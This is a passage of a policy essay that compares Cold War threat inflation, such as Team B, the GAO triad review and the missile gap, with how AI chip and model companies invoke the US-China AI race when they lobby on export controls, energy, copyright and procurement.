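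The air-defence panel thought the Soviet Union might already be able to stop "most, if not all" of a few hundred attacking bombers. Hafemeister (1997), in *Reflections on the GAO Report on the Nuclear Triad*, takes this to mean that the defences would shoot down more than 99% of them. That reading is harsher than the wording requires, but he is more convincing when he notes that the panel's projected improvements never came close to happening.

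The CIA's regular analysts were not consistently complacent or alarmist. In 1976, before Team B reported, they roughly doubled their estimate of the share of the Soviet economy that went to defence. A CIA review in 1989 found that every annual intelligence estimate from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how quickly Soviet strategic forces would modernise. Replacing the official analysts with more hawkish outsiders would have made that error worse.

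Hafemeister, drawing on work by Anne Cahn, considers Team B a leading source of pressure for the arms build-up under Presidents Carter and Reagan. The timing only partly supports this. Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in June 1977, six months after the panels finished. Reagan revived it in 1981, but by then the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and he had won an election campaigning for more weapons. Team B's members had reasons other than Pentagon contracts to want a build-up, and a check on financial interests would have missed most of them.

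### The General Accounting Office's review

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, made the broadest check of American claims. In April 1990 the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked it to evaluate new nuclear bombers, land-based missiles and submarine missiles, which together were expected to cost about $350 billion over their lifetimes. The auditors drew on about 250 major technical reports, 43 of them on the Soviet threat, and conducted more than 200 interviews, according to their testimony in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Evaluation of the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Triad* (1994).

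Chelimsky (1992), in *Unclassified Summary Statement on the GAO Triad Project*, reported "systematic disparities" between the claims and the data. The Pentagon had justified the B-2 stealth bomber partly by citing the Soviet air defences it would have to get through. The auditors compared forecasts with evidence for 1972 to 1991 and found that the Soviet Union had never deployed the defences the B-2 was meant to defeat.

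They also rejected the "window of vulnerability", the fear that Soviet missiles could destroy America's land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Analysts had predicted this by assuming the highest estimates of Soviet accuracy, explosive power and reliability all at once, and by ignoring American warning systems and the submarines and bombers that would survive to retaliate. Submarines were even harder to find than most people thought. Yet officials had often used fears of a breakthrough in detecting them to justify expensive weapons elsewhere, Chelimsky (1993) told the Senate in *The U.S. Nuclear Triad*. Those fears helped the air force in its competition with the navy.

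Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary for most of the 1980s, didn't deny using worst-case analysis, replying, "You can't afford to be wrong." Realists make the same case for preparing for the worst, but caution can't explain the whole pattern. A planner who assumed the worst about Soviet weapons should also have assumed the worst about untested American ones. Instead, the Pentagon tended to overstate what its new weapons could do and understate what its old ones could. For example, it published only the head-on radar measurement for the B-1B bomber, although the plane was much easier to detect from the side and rear. Senator John Glenn, who chaired the hearing, observed that all the errors pointed towards buying more.

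Glenn's summary needs some qualification. Hafemeister, who worked on the hearing for Glenn's committee, lists several official beliefs that the auditors' data supported, such as the reliability of communications with missile silos. The GAO was examining the Pentagon's case for weapons, and its public statements contain little about what manufacturers told officials. Those statements are better evidence that the estimates served the buyers of new weapons than of who caused the errors.

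The review came too late to save most of the money. By the time the auditors reported in September 1992, the Soviet Union had been gone for nine months and President Bush had already cut the planned B-2 fleet to 20 aircraft. Those 20 were expected to cost $44.4 billion to acquire. Per warhead that would reach its target, the B-2 cost two and a half to five times as much as the navy's newest submarine missile.

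### The atomic bomb, the later missile build-up and biological weapons

American officials also badly underestimated some threats. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and would most probably have one by mid-1953. Soviet scientists tested one on 29 August 1949. An American weather plane picked up radioactive dust on 3 September, but the CIA repeated its July estimate in a memorandum of 20 September, before the news had reached the people who wrote it. Truman announced the test three days later.

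A late date for the Soviet bomb suited an administration that was holding down military spending, but there is little sign that anyone altered the estimate for this reason. Analysts knew too little about Soviet uranium supplies and didn't realise how much spies had passed on about the American bomb. The Soviet test showed within weeks that they were wrong. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, but general military spending didn't rise sharply until the Korean War.

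After the missile gap, the agencies made a longer run of underestimates. In *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8–63* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1963), they forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1969. They saw no sign that it wanted to match the United States in numbers of missiles and bombers, and expected it to build at a moderate pace. By mid-1969 it had about 1,000 launchers, close to the American total, and was still building more.

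Albert Wohlstetter, the RAND analyst who had warned about unprotected bomber bases, used this record in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) to dispute the belief of many Pentagon critics that regular overestimates of Soviet forces drove American spending. He collected 51 forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that defence secretaries had given Congress since 1962, and compared each with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The low end of the forecast range never exceeded the real number, the middle did twice, and the high end did only nine times. He also showed that American spending on strategic forces had been falling, when the critics' belief implied it should have been rising.

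Several writers replied to Wohlstetter, including Michael Nacht in *The Delicate Balance of Error* (1975). They objected that the period he studied began just after the bomber and missile gaps, and that his count left out missile defences. American officials had expected the Soviet Union to build these more widely than it did, and this fear helped to justify putting several warheads on each American missile. The Soviet build-up may also have been a response to the American one of the early 1960s. These objections weaken Wohlstetter's claim that there was no arms race, but his count still contradicts the belief that American officials always overestimated the Soviet threat.

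Defence Secretary McNamara wanted to stop at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and low forecasts of Soviet numbers made that easier. The intelligence agencies had no such plan to defend, but they had recently been embarrassed by forecasts that were far too high, which may have made them cautious. Satellites soon showed them missile silos under construction, so their counts of existing launchers were fairly accurate, but their forecasts stayed too low for several years because they kept expecting the Soviet Union to stop building.

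Biological weapons were much easier to hide. In the 1956 estimate that produced the bomber gap, the agencies correctly reported Soviet research on anthrax, plague and other diseases. The United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969, and both countries signed a treaty banning them in 1972. Soviet leaders then secretly expanded their programme, partly through a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

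In April 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory killed at least 64 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a weapons plant, but the Soviet government blamed infected meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and prominent supporter of the treaty banning biological weapons, thought the Soviet explanation plausible, but he later led the investigation that disproved it. Meanwhile, the Reagan administration damaged its credibility by accusing the Soviet Union and its allies of spreading a toxic "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, which Meselson and others identified as bee droppings. Western governments learned the true scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

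American firms had no biological weapons to sell in these years, and the market for defences against them was small. This fits the idea that a threat gets less attention when nobody profits from it, but secrecy is the simpler explanation, because a germ laboratory can look like a vaccine factory from above, while a missile silo is hard to mistake for anything else.

### Pressure from Soviet industry

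*Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a Pentagon-funded study, contains interviews with about twenty former Soviet officers, officials and weapons specialists. It concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how strongly American nuclear forces deterred Soviet leaders, who knew that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe.

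The interviews also showed that Soviet industry had contributed to the build-up. Defence ministries and design bureaus used powerful friends in the Communist Party to supply more weapons than the armed forces had asked for, including some that commanders didn't want. Stopping a production line meant idle workers and missed targets. In the 1970s two rival bureaus each designed a replacement for the same missile, and the government put both into service.

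Retired officers had reasons to blame the factories, and they were recalling events from up to thirty years earlier. If they were right, though, American analysts could have counted Soviet missiles correctly and still mistaken a factory's surplus for part of a plan for war. Analysts who asked only how many missiles Soviet strategy required would also tend to forecast too few, which could help explain the underestimates of the 1960s. The Soviet ministries had no shareholders but gained budgets and influence from every order, so a supplier can have an interest in more weapons even without private profit.

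### How the cases were chosen

The table sets the errors side by side. The dates of correction are approximate, because most estimates changed gradually.

| Case | Who stood to gain | Claim or forecast | Later evidence | Time to correction | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War scare, 1948 | Aircraft makers, armed forces, supporters of the Marshall Plan | War could come suddenly | No attack | Months | Brief rise, then tight budgets until Korea |
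| Bomber gap, 1955–58 | Air force, Boeing | 700 heavy bombers by mid-1959 | Probably 100–150 | 2–3 years | Congress added money; the White House refused further B-52s |
| Nuclear-powered bomber, 1958 | General Electric, Convair, Pratt & Whitney, air force, navy | Test flights under way | No such aircraft | Days for Eisenhower, 2–3 years for the estimates | Cuts in 1959, cancellation in 1961 |
| Team B, 1976 | Mainly opponents of détente | About 500 Backfires by early 1984 | 235 | Up to 8 years | B-1 cancelled in 1977, revived in 1981 |
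| Threats behind new strategic weapons, 1970s–80s | Armed services and their contractors | Much stronger air defences; vulnerable silos and submarines | Defences never deployed; other dangers overstated | Up to 20 years | Programmes costing about $350 billion over their lifetimes |
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | Few, beyond officials holding down spending | Most probably mid-1953 | August 1949 | Weeks | Hydrogen bomb work continued |
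| Soviet ICBMs, 1960s | Officials limiting the American force | 400–700 launchers by mid-1969 | About 1,000 | Several years | Missile numbers held steady; more warheads on each |
| Biological weapons, 1970s–80s | Few | A limited programme, if any | Tens of thousands of staff | More than 15 years | Little response until the 1990s |

Five of these eight errors made the Soviet Union look more dangerous than it was, but that doesn't mean five in eight warnings were false, because historians study these cases for their famous mistakes. Suppose officials gave 100 warnings, 20 of them false, and historians wrote books about half of the false ones and a tenth of the true ones. Readers would find ten false warnings and eight true ones, and might conclude that most warnings were false when four out of five were true.

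Some true warnings are also hard to recognise afterwards. If the Marshall Plan and American rearmament prevented a war in Europe, the fears of 1948 would look as groundless today as they would if there had never been any danger.

A better method is to choose a complete series of forecasts before checking any of them, as Wohlstetter did with 51 forecasts and the CIA did with its estimates from 1974 to 1986. The choice of period still matters, since the forecasts Wohlstetter checked were mostly too low and the CIA's were consistently too high. Both series consist of government forecasts. Nobody kept a similar record of what contractors told officials, so we can't calculate how often suppliers' warnings were wrong.

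## What compute sellers say, ask for and gain

Today's compute sellers testify in public, and the publicly traded ones must also tell investors how government policy affects their income. Nvidia has done both at length, so anyone can compare what its chief executive tells Washington with what the company stands to earn.

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that America "must win", then set out three principles: the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology; America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country; and open models, which anyone can download and adapt, help Americans to innovate. His written statement didn't ask for permission to sell any particular chip to China. But according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), when Senator Katie Britt pressed him on such sales, he argued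 that older generations of American chips should be free to compete abroad if the government allows it.

All three principles suit Nvidia. The first favours exports. The second does little harm to its sales, because American companies already buy most of its chips and it could still sell older ones to China. The benefit of the third is less obvious. In a quarterly report to investors, Nvidia (2026) explained that open models increase demand for its products, and warned that restrictions on applications built on Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi could hurt its business. If a company in Brazil runs a Chinese model on Nvidia chips, Nvidia can count that as a success for American technology, even though an American model seller has lost a customer.

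### From the diffusion rule to the H200

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences for exports of advanced AI chips worldwide. It divided countries into three tiers and put most of them in the second, below close allies but above China. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice-president for government affairs, responded that the rule would squander America's technological lead without making the country safer. He argued that America wins by competing and sharing its technology. In May the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule.

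Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker AI chip, to stay within earlier limits on sales to China. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence too. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in that quarter and a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer had buyers for. In May Huang called the export controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He met Trump in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant H20 licences.

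The timing suggests that Huang changed the president's mind, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 decision was part of a deal to get rare-earth magnets from China. He also argued, much as Nvidia does, that America should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Lutnick may have learned this argument from Nvidia or found it a convenient way to defend a trade concession.

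The government then asked Nvidia for 15% of its revenue from the licensed chips. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, argued that every licensed sale would benefit the American economy (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia also repeated its request to sell China a modified version of Blackwell, its newest generation of chips at the time. "The AI race is on, and Blackwell is the platform at its center," Huang said when the company reported results that August (Fortune, 2025). He was speaking to investors, for whom a race means customers competing to buy chips.

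The licences earned Nvidia very little. In August it estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in one quarter if the political problems were resolved. But China's government restricted the purchases, and by late October licensed sales had brought in about $50 million, according to Game Industry Library (2025).

In November 2025 Huang told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race, citing its cheaper energy and lighter regulation. Within hours he issued a softer statement, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind" and calling on America to win by racing ahead and attracting developers worldwide. The first remark supported deregulation and more American power plants, and the second supported exports. He gave no estimate in either that anyone could check.

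Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. From February 2026 the US government licensed small amounts for particular customers, and China's government again restricted purchases. Nvidia took another charge, of $0.4 billion, and shipped only a fraction of what the licences allowed. In the quarter to July 2026 those shipments made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia also absorbed the 25% tariff because it couldn't pass any of the cost on to customers.

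Nvidia thus twice won permission to sell to China but gained little either time. This suggests that the company doesn't always get what it wants. If its lobbying brought about the licences, though, they are still a sign of influence, even though Beijing's later refusal made that influence less valuable.

### What Nvidia earns from China and elsewhere

In the financial year that ended in January 2022, the last before controls on its AI chips, Nvidia had $7.1 billion of sales to China, or 26% of its revenue. Much of the $7.1 billion came from video-game graphics chips. That figure isn't strictly comparable with those below, because Nvidia then counted sales by billing address and now counts them by where its direct customers have their headquarters. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) describes the change. The table's figures for sales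 to China come from edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, a copy of part of Nvidia's annual report, and the data-centre totals for the last two years come from Nvidia's *Q227 Revenue by Market Platform Slides*.

| Year ending in late January | Total revenue | From customers based in China | China's share | Data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $60.9bn | $12.3bn | 20% | $47.5bn |
| 2025 | $130.5bn | $25.0bn | 19% | $115.2bn |
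| 2026 | $215.9bn | $19.7bn | 9% | $193.7bn |

Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers doubled in the year after Washington tightened export controls in October 2023. They fell only after the H20 decision, and Nvidia's total revenue still rose by 65%. The Chinese sales figures roughly measure what China receives, because they include gaming chips and because a server maker based in Taiwan may resell to anyone, including buyers in China.

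Nvidia has continued to grow without China. In the quarter to October 2026, its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Its forecast of $130 billion in total revenue for the following quarter assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). In August 2025, Huang valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year if Nvidia could sell competitive products there. That is only about 12% of Nvidia's annual data-centre revenue at the latest quarterly rate.

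Nvidia has much more money at stake in continued spending elsewhere. The largest cloud and internet companies accounted for $60.1 billion of its revenue in the October quarter. Nvidia has committed to $390 billion of future supplies, up from $119 billion in the spring. By July it had invested $99 billion in shares of other companies, and in August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will rent. If AI spending slowed, Nvidia could lose sales and also have to pay for unwanted chips and buildings.

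Nvidia therefore gains when the race leads Americans and their allies to build more data centres, and loses when it leads Washington to restrict exports. Nobody has measured either effect. Most of its customers would buy chips to compete with one another even if China had no AI industry, so the race narrative can explain at most part of its sales.

### The case for selling to a rival

In 2025 the White House defined winning the AI race as having the world run on American technology. By that definition, selling chips to a Chinese company can count as a gain, though it would be self-defeating if winning meant having the most computing power. Huang can therefore agree with the most hawkish senator that America must win and still ask to sell to China.

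Nvidia's case rests on its software as much as its chips. Developers write programs for its chips with CUDA, a set of tools Nvidia has built up since 2006, and moving those programs to another company's chips takes time and money. The more people use CUDA, the more software there is for it, which attracts more users. Huang often points out that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If they can't buy Nvidia chips, they will have to write for Huawei's, and their work will make Huawei's chips more useful to everyone else.

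Controls also give Huawei a home market where its strongest competitor can't sell. Huawei gains revenue for research, and large customers who will tolerate early faults and help fix them. Later it could export cheap, well-tested systems, along with Chinese models designed to run on them. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that its exclusion from China had already helped competitors gain more developers and customers and challenge it worldwide. It also said that slow and unpredictable licensing pushes customers in the Middle East and elsewhere towards other suppliers. If this is right, the controls could leave the United States with less influence over AI than if its companies had kept selling.

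Nvidia has a reason to exaggerate this danger. The stronger Huawei looks, the less an export ban seems to achieve, so on this issue a high estimate of Chinese ability supports selling to China. The claim is slightly more credible because Nvidia repeated it to investors, who can sue a company for misleading them. But fear of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every possible risk, and Nvidia gave no figures for how many developers it had lost.

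Supporters of controls, including Anthropic, reply that computing power matters most now. A Chinese laboratory with more chips can train stronger models and serve more users, whichever company made the chips. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Huawei has had more trouble getting advanced manufacturing and high-speed memory than finding customers, and separate controls restrict its access to that manufacturing and memory. Refusing to sell H200s to Chinese companies therefore doesn't increase Huawei's chip output, at least in the short run.

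They also doubt that dependence on American chips is worth much. It gives Washington leverage only if Washington is willing to cut off the supply, which Nvidia opposes. Huang told CNN in July 2025 that China's armed forces wouldn't rely on American chips, because the United States could cut off the supply at any time. Chinese officials can apply the same reasoning to the rest of their economy. China's government had been subsidising a domestic chip industry for years before the first AI chip controls, and in 2025 and 2026 it turned away chips that Washington was willing to sell.

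Those refusals are the best evidence against the idea that lifting controls would keep Chinese developers loyal to Nvidia. Nvidia blames American policy for some of the mistrust. In September 2025 Chinese competition regulators made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had treated Chinese customers unfairly by selling them the weakened chips that American rules required. After members of Congress proposed requiring security features in AI chips, Chinese officials put buyers off the H20 by publicly questioning whether it had built-in security weaknesses, which Nvidia denied. These events may well have hastened China's turn to its own chips, but allowing sales again can't undo them.

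Nvidia's recent accounts don't fit the common argument for exports that foreign sales pay for the research that keeps America ahead. In the quarter to July 2026 the company spent $7.1 billion on research and development and $19.7 billion on buying back its own shares, enough to have more than tripled its research budget without selling another chip to China.

The rest of the disagreement is largely about how soon AI will transform military and economic power. If that happens within two or three years, the chips China lacks in those years matter more than which software its developers use in 2035. If it takes decades, losing developers to Huawei could be the more serious mistake. Someone can therefore accept every fact on Nvidia's side and still favour controls because they expect AI to advance quickly.

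### Megaspeed and the assurances about smuggling

The case for selling abroad also depends on chips staying where Nvidia sells them. Huang assured people for years that they did, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. On 1 December 2026, two House committees questioned him in private for more than eleven hours. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat who took part, said Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Two days later, Huang told the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

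The diversion usually happens several steps after Nvidia's sale. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers for data centres and cloud companies. Those buyers may then rent the servers to someone else. Nvidia's accounts don't show where the chips end up. In the quarter to July 2025, for instance, Nvidia billed $10.1 billion to customers in Singapore, but said it almost always shipped the products somewhere else. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang replied that their users were "not my customers" and that identifying them was a real problem.

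The inquiry centres on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) sets out what is known about Nvidia's dealings with it. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 and calls this voluntary, because the Commerce Department had neither blacklisted the company nor sent Nvidia a formal letter requiring a licence. But Commerce investigators had asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed a month earlier, which was at least a strong hint of official concern. According to the House committee's Republican majority, Huang couldn't say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned, what checks it had made, or why it had stopped.

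Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, whom American officials suspect of spying for China. (They aren't related.) He says that he never gave her confidential information, didn't believe she was a spy, and received no warning about her from the government. He had resigned by 12 November, and Kress became interim chief executive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*). Less than two weeks later the board voted unanimously to bring him back, saying that information from the government had left it confident that he posed no national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*).

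Huang testified that Trump called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board. The offer shows how close Huang had become to the administration that decides which chips Nvidia may export, but not that any export licence depended on the relationship.

Nobody has publicly established that Megaspeed itself sent chips to China, how many Nvidia chips reached China by any route, or whether Nvidia knew. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the Senate hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. Even so, Huang has grown more cautious. He told the House that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". Two days later he told the Senate only that he "did not believe" it was doing so, and promised to keep investigating.

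Huang's earlier assurances were wrong in a way that helped Nvidia's sales. He could have been wrong without lying, because a company that earns money from each sale has little reason to look hard for buyers it would have to turn away. But Nvidia warned investors that it could face penalties for breaking export controls even if it didn't know about the violation.

Nvidia has since created two senior compliance posts and a board committee on export controls. It has also developed Fleet Intelligence, a system that checks the identity and location of its chips, though Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept it. Three months earlier, the company had told investors that a government requirement to build tracking or remote limits into the chips could create security weaknesses and reduce demand. Both concerns are reasonable, but smugglers are the customers least likely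 to accept a voluntary system.

Some evidence also counts against the government. Meeks asked why the administration hadn't told Nvidia about its concerns and hadn't vetted the H200 licences more carefully, and the Senate committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he refuses to testify. The diffusion rule that Nvidia opposed would have required licences for large shipments to Singapore. But it would have done little about Megaspeed, because companies didn't have to comply until May 2025 and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later.

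The senators who attacked Huang didn't question the race itself. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opened the hearing by saying that "losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit. Their questions tested his claims about smuggling well, because the senators and Huang wanted different answers. Huang and Scott both said that America must win, so neither had any reason to ask the other how close China was.

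### AMD and the cloud companies

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, makes a similar argument with less money at stake. In May 2025 its chief executive, Lisa Su, told a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race" that countries unable to get American chips would turn to other suppliers, whose products would improve with use. The April 2025 licensing decision also covered a chip AMD sold in China, and the company expected to lose about $1.5 billion of revenue that year, roughly 6% of its 2024 total.

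The cloud companies Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle worry less about selling to China than about finding enough electricity and building fast enough. At the same hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that the country whose technology is most widely adopted by the rest of the world would win the race. He asked for faster federal permits, a better electricity grid and more training for electricians and other skilled workers. Google asked for more energy and faster permits when the White House invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan. Microsoft, Google and Oracle also objected to the diffusion rule. Oracle was planning to spend more than $6.5 billion on cloud services in Malaysia, which was in the rule's second tier. Oracle's Ken Glueck predicted that the rule would give much of the world market to Chinese competitors.

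These companies would want power and permits even if China had no AI industry. In the summer of 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that electricity was the biggest limit on how fast its cloud business could expand, which is an ordinary commercial problem. The race gives officials a reason to solve it ahead of other people's problems, such as household electricity bills or local objections to a new power line. That may be a good reason, since a country gains little from chips it can't power. But it doesn't justify special treatment for every data centre, because many of them will serve online shopping and office software.

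Nvidia now shares these concerns. It says that a lack of land, power, completed buildings or capital for its customers could limit its growth, and it lists delayed permits and community opposition among the risks.

The cloud companies and Nvidia disagree when chips are scarce. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Microsoft supported it publicly and Amazon privately, *The Wall Street Journal* reported. Both stood to get chips sooner. Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and later warned investors that the act could let private companies overturn the president's licensing decisions. Huang's second principle, that America should get the best chips first, is close to what the act would have required. Congress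 left the act out of the final bill that December.

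## What model sellers say, ask for and gain

Nvidia sees Chinese AI laboratories as customers, but OpenAI and Anthropic compete with them. The two model sellers therefore gain when Washington keeps chips away from China and when companies and friendly governments avoid Chinese models. Like most American AI firms, they also want cheap electricity and government contracts.

### Comments on the Action Plan

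In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) noted that officials had already made clear that beating China was a priority. The firms that answered in March therefore knew which arguments were likely to please those officials.

Of the four companies, OpenAI relied most heavily on China to make its case. Its vice-president for global affairs, Lehane (2025), wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China and found that it came up in every proposal. Anthropic (2025) cited China mainly to support chip controls and government testing. Meta called open models essential to beating China, in a comment quoted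 in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) mentions China only in a passage on patents, though Google also wrote of a "global AI competition" in which America's lead was not assured.

The table compares the main requests. Meta's come from Platformer and from a trade-press summary, PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*.

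| Subject | What the firms asked for | The link they drew to China | Effect on their business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | OpenAI, Google: keep training on copyrighted work legal. Meta: an executive order calling it fair use | OpenAI: Chinese developers will use the data anyway | Cheaper data, fewer lawsuits |
| State laws | OpenAI: relief from state rules on frontier-model security for firms that join a voluntary federal scheme. Google: a federal law overriding state rules on frontier models. Meta: warned against conflicting state rules | OpenAI: states can enforce their laws more easily on American firms | Lower legal costs, less liability |
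| Energy and data centres | OpenAI: tax credits, loans and government guarantees. Google: faster permits and a better grid. Anthropic: 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | OpenAI: China can marshal resources quickly | Faster growth, with taxpayers bearing some of the risk |
| Government purchasing | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic: faster buying. Meta: open models wherever possible | OpenAI: China has ambitious targets for official use | More sales, or wider use of Meta's free models |
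| Exports | Anthropic: tighter chip controls. OpenAI: strict controls on China, looser ones elsewhere. Google: "balanced" controls. Meta: none on open models | Anthropic: controls extend America's lead. Meta: without open American models, DeepSeek would set the standard | Weaker Chinese rivals for OpenAI and Anthropic, more foreign sales for OpenAI and Google, freedom to release models for Meta |
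| Testing | Anthropic: federal testing, compulsory if evidence shows critical risks. OpenAI, Google: voluntary testing | Anthropic: DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about biological weapons | Some cost, lower for firms that already test |

Google wanted much the same as OpenAI on copyright, state laws, electricity and federal purchasing, but didn't cite China in support of any of them. According to Platformer, OpenAI and Meta both used the success of DeepSeek's R1 to justify policies they had sought before most people had heard of the company. (Its columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.) Two months before R1 came out, Meta's president of global affairs, Clegg (2024), presented its open Llama models as a help in the global race in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. Chinese developers can use open models too, which complicates that argument. Platformer notes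 that researchers have already used Llama to build applications for China's military.

OpenAI made its boldest claim about fair use, the American doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers can use any data and American firms lose fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". But American firms could still pay for licences, and Platformer's columnist thought it absurd that paying would instantly lose the race. Lehane did not estimate what licences would cost or how much worse a model would be without unlicensed data. Google argued more modestly that negotiations with data holders are often slow and unpredictable.

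OpenAI also had a commercial reason to warn about DeepSeek, which gives away models that compete with OpenAI's paid ones. Lehane compared DeepSeek to Huawei and suggested that friendly countries keep Chinese models that create security risks out of their data centres. GZERO Media (2025) quotes Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, who called OpenAI's references to Chinese models a "competitive play". The security worries may be justified, but a ban would help OpenAI either way. A model seller wants officials to think that China is close behind and customers to think that Chinese models are no better. Lehane made both points, writing that R1 showed the US lead was narrowing, but that R1 was at best on a par with several American models.

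Other requests would mainly help a firm against American competitors. OpenAI wanted to shorten the 12-to-18-month security approval for AI tools that agencies buy. Its suggested criteria included the seller having its own model in the top 20 on a recognised test, which would favour OpenAI over companies that build on other firms' models. Google urged the government to rely less on "legacy" suppliers and to consider action against anticompetitive bundling, which could help Google take government work from Microsoft.

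The firms disagreed most about exports. OpenAI proposed keeping the three tiers of the Biden administration's diffusion rule, but moving many more countries into the top one and removing the caps on how much computing power countries could buy. Lehane described the whole world except China and its few allies as the "Total Addressable Market", a term from sales planning. Google complained that the rule put a disproportionate burden on American cloud companies. Anthropic wanted the rule tightened to discourage smuggling, with a lower limit on what buyers in second-tier countries could order without a licence. The existing limit was 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million. Anthropic also asked the government to restrict exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, which it did five weeks later. Members of Congress had been asking for the same restriction since January, so the timing doesn't show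 that Anthropic caused the decision.

Anthropic's requests served its own interests as plainly as the other firms' did. It wanted the government to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to each one. It also wanted 50 gigawatts of power for American AI alone. Google cited a forecast that demand from AI data centres worldwide would rise by less than that, nearly 40 gigawatts, between 2024 and 2026. But Anthropic didn't ask for relief from state laws or for help with copyright, although it later paid $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books. It lost little by not asking, because it would have shared the benefits if the other firms had succeeded.

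When the plan appeared in July, Anthropic said many of the recommendations matched its own. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* again asked for strict export controls and for standards to make AI development more transparent.

### An "AGI Manhattan Project"

In 2017, before OpenAI had much to sell, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer takes this account from *The New Yorker* and doesn't name the official.

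China published a national AI plan in 2017 that aimed for world leadership by 2030, so Altman had some reason to expect heavy Chinese spending. But a public plan to develop an industry is very different from a Manhattan Project. Transformer reports that China's government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require.

OpenAI was still a non-profit in 2017, so like the Soviet weapons ministries, it had no shareholders to enrich but could gain a much larger budget. It didn't get the billions from Washington but later raised them from Microsoft. If the official's account is right, the pitch failed much as Lanphier's did at the CIA.

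### Palantir and Scale AI

Palantir and Scale AI sell to the armed forces, so fear of China's military can bring them orders directly. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has said that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Both firms pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and the Pentagon's request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer.

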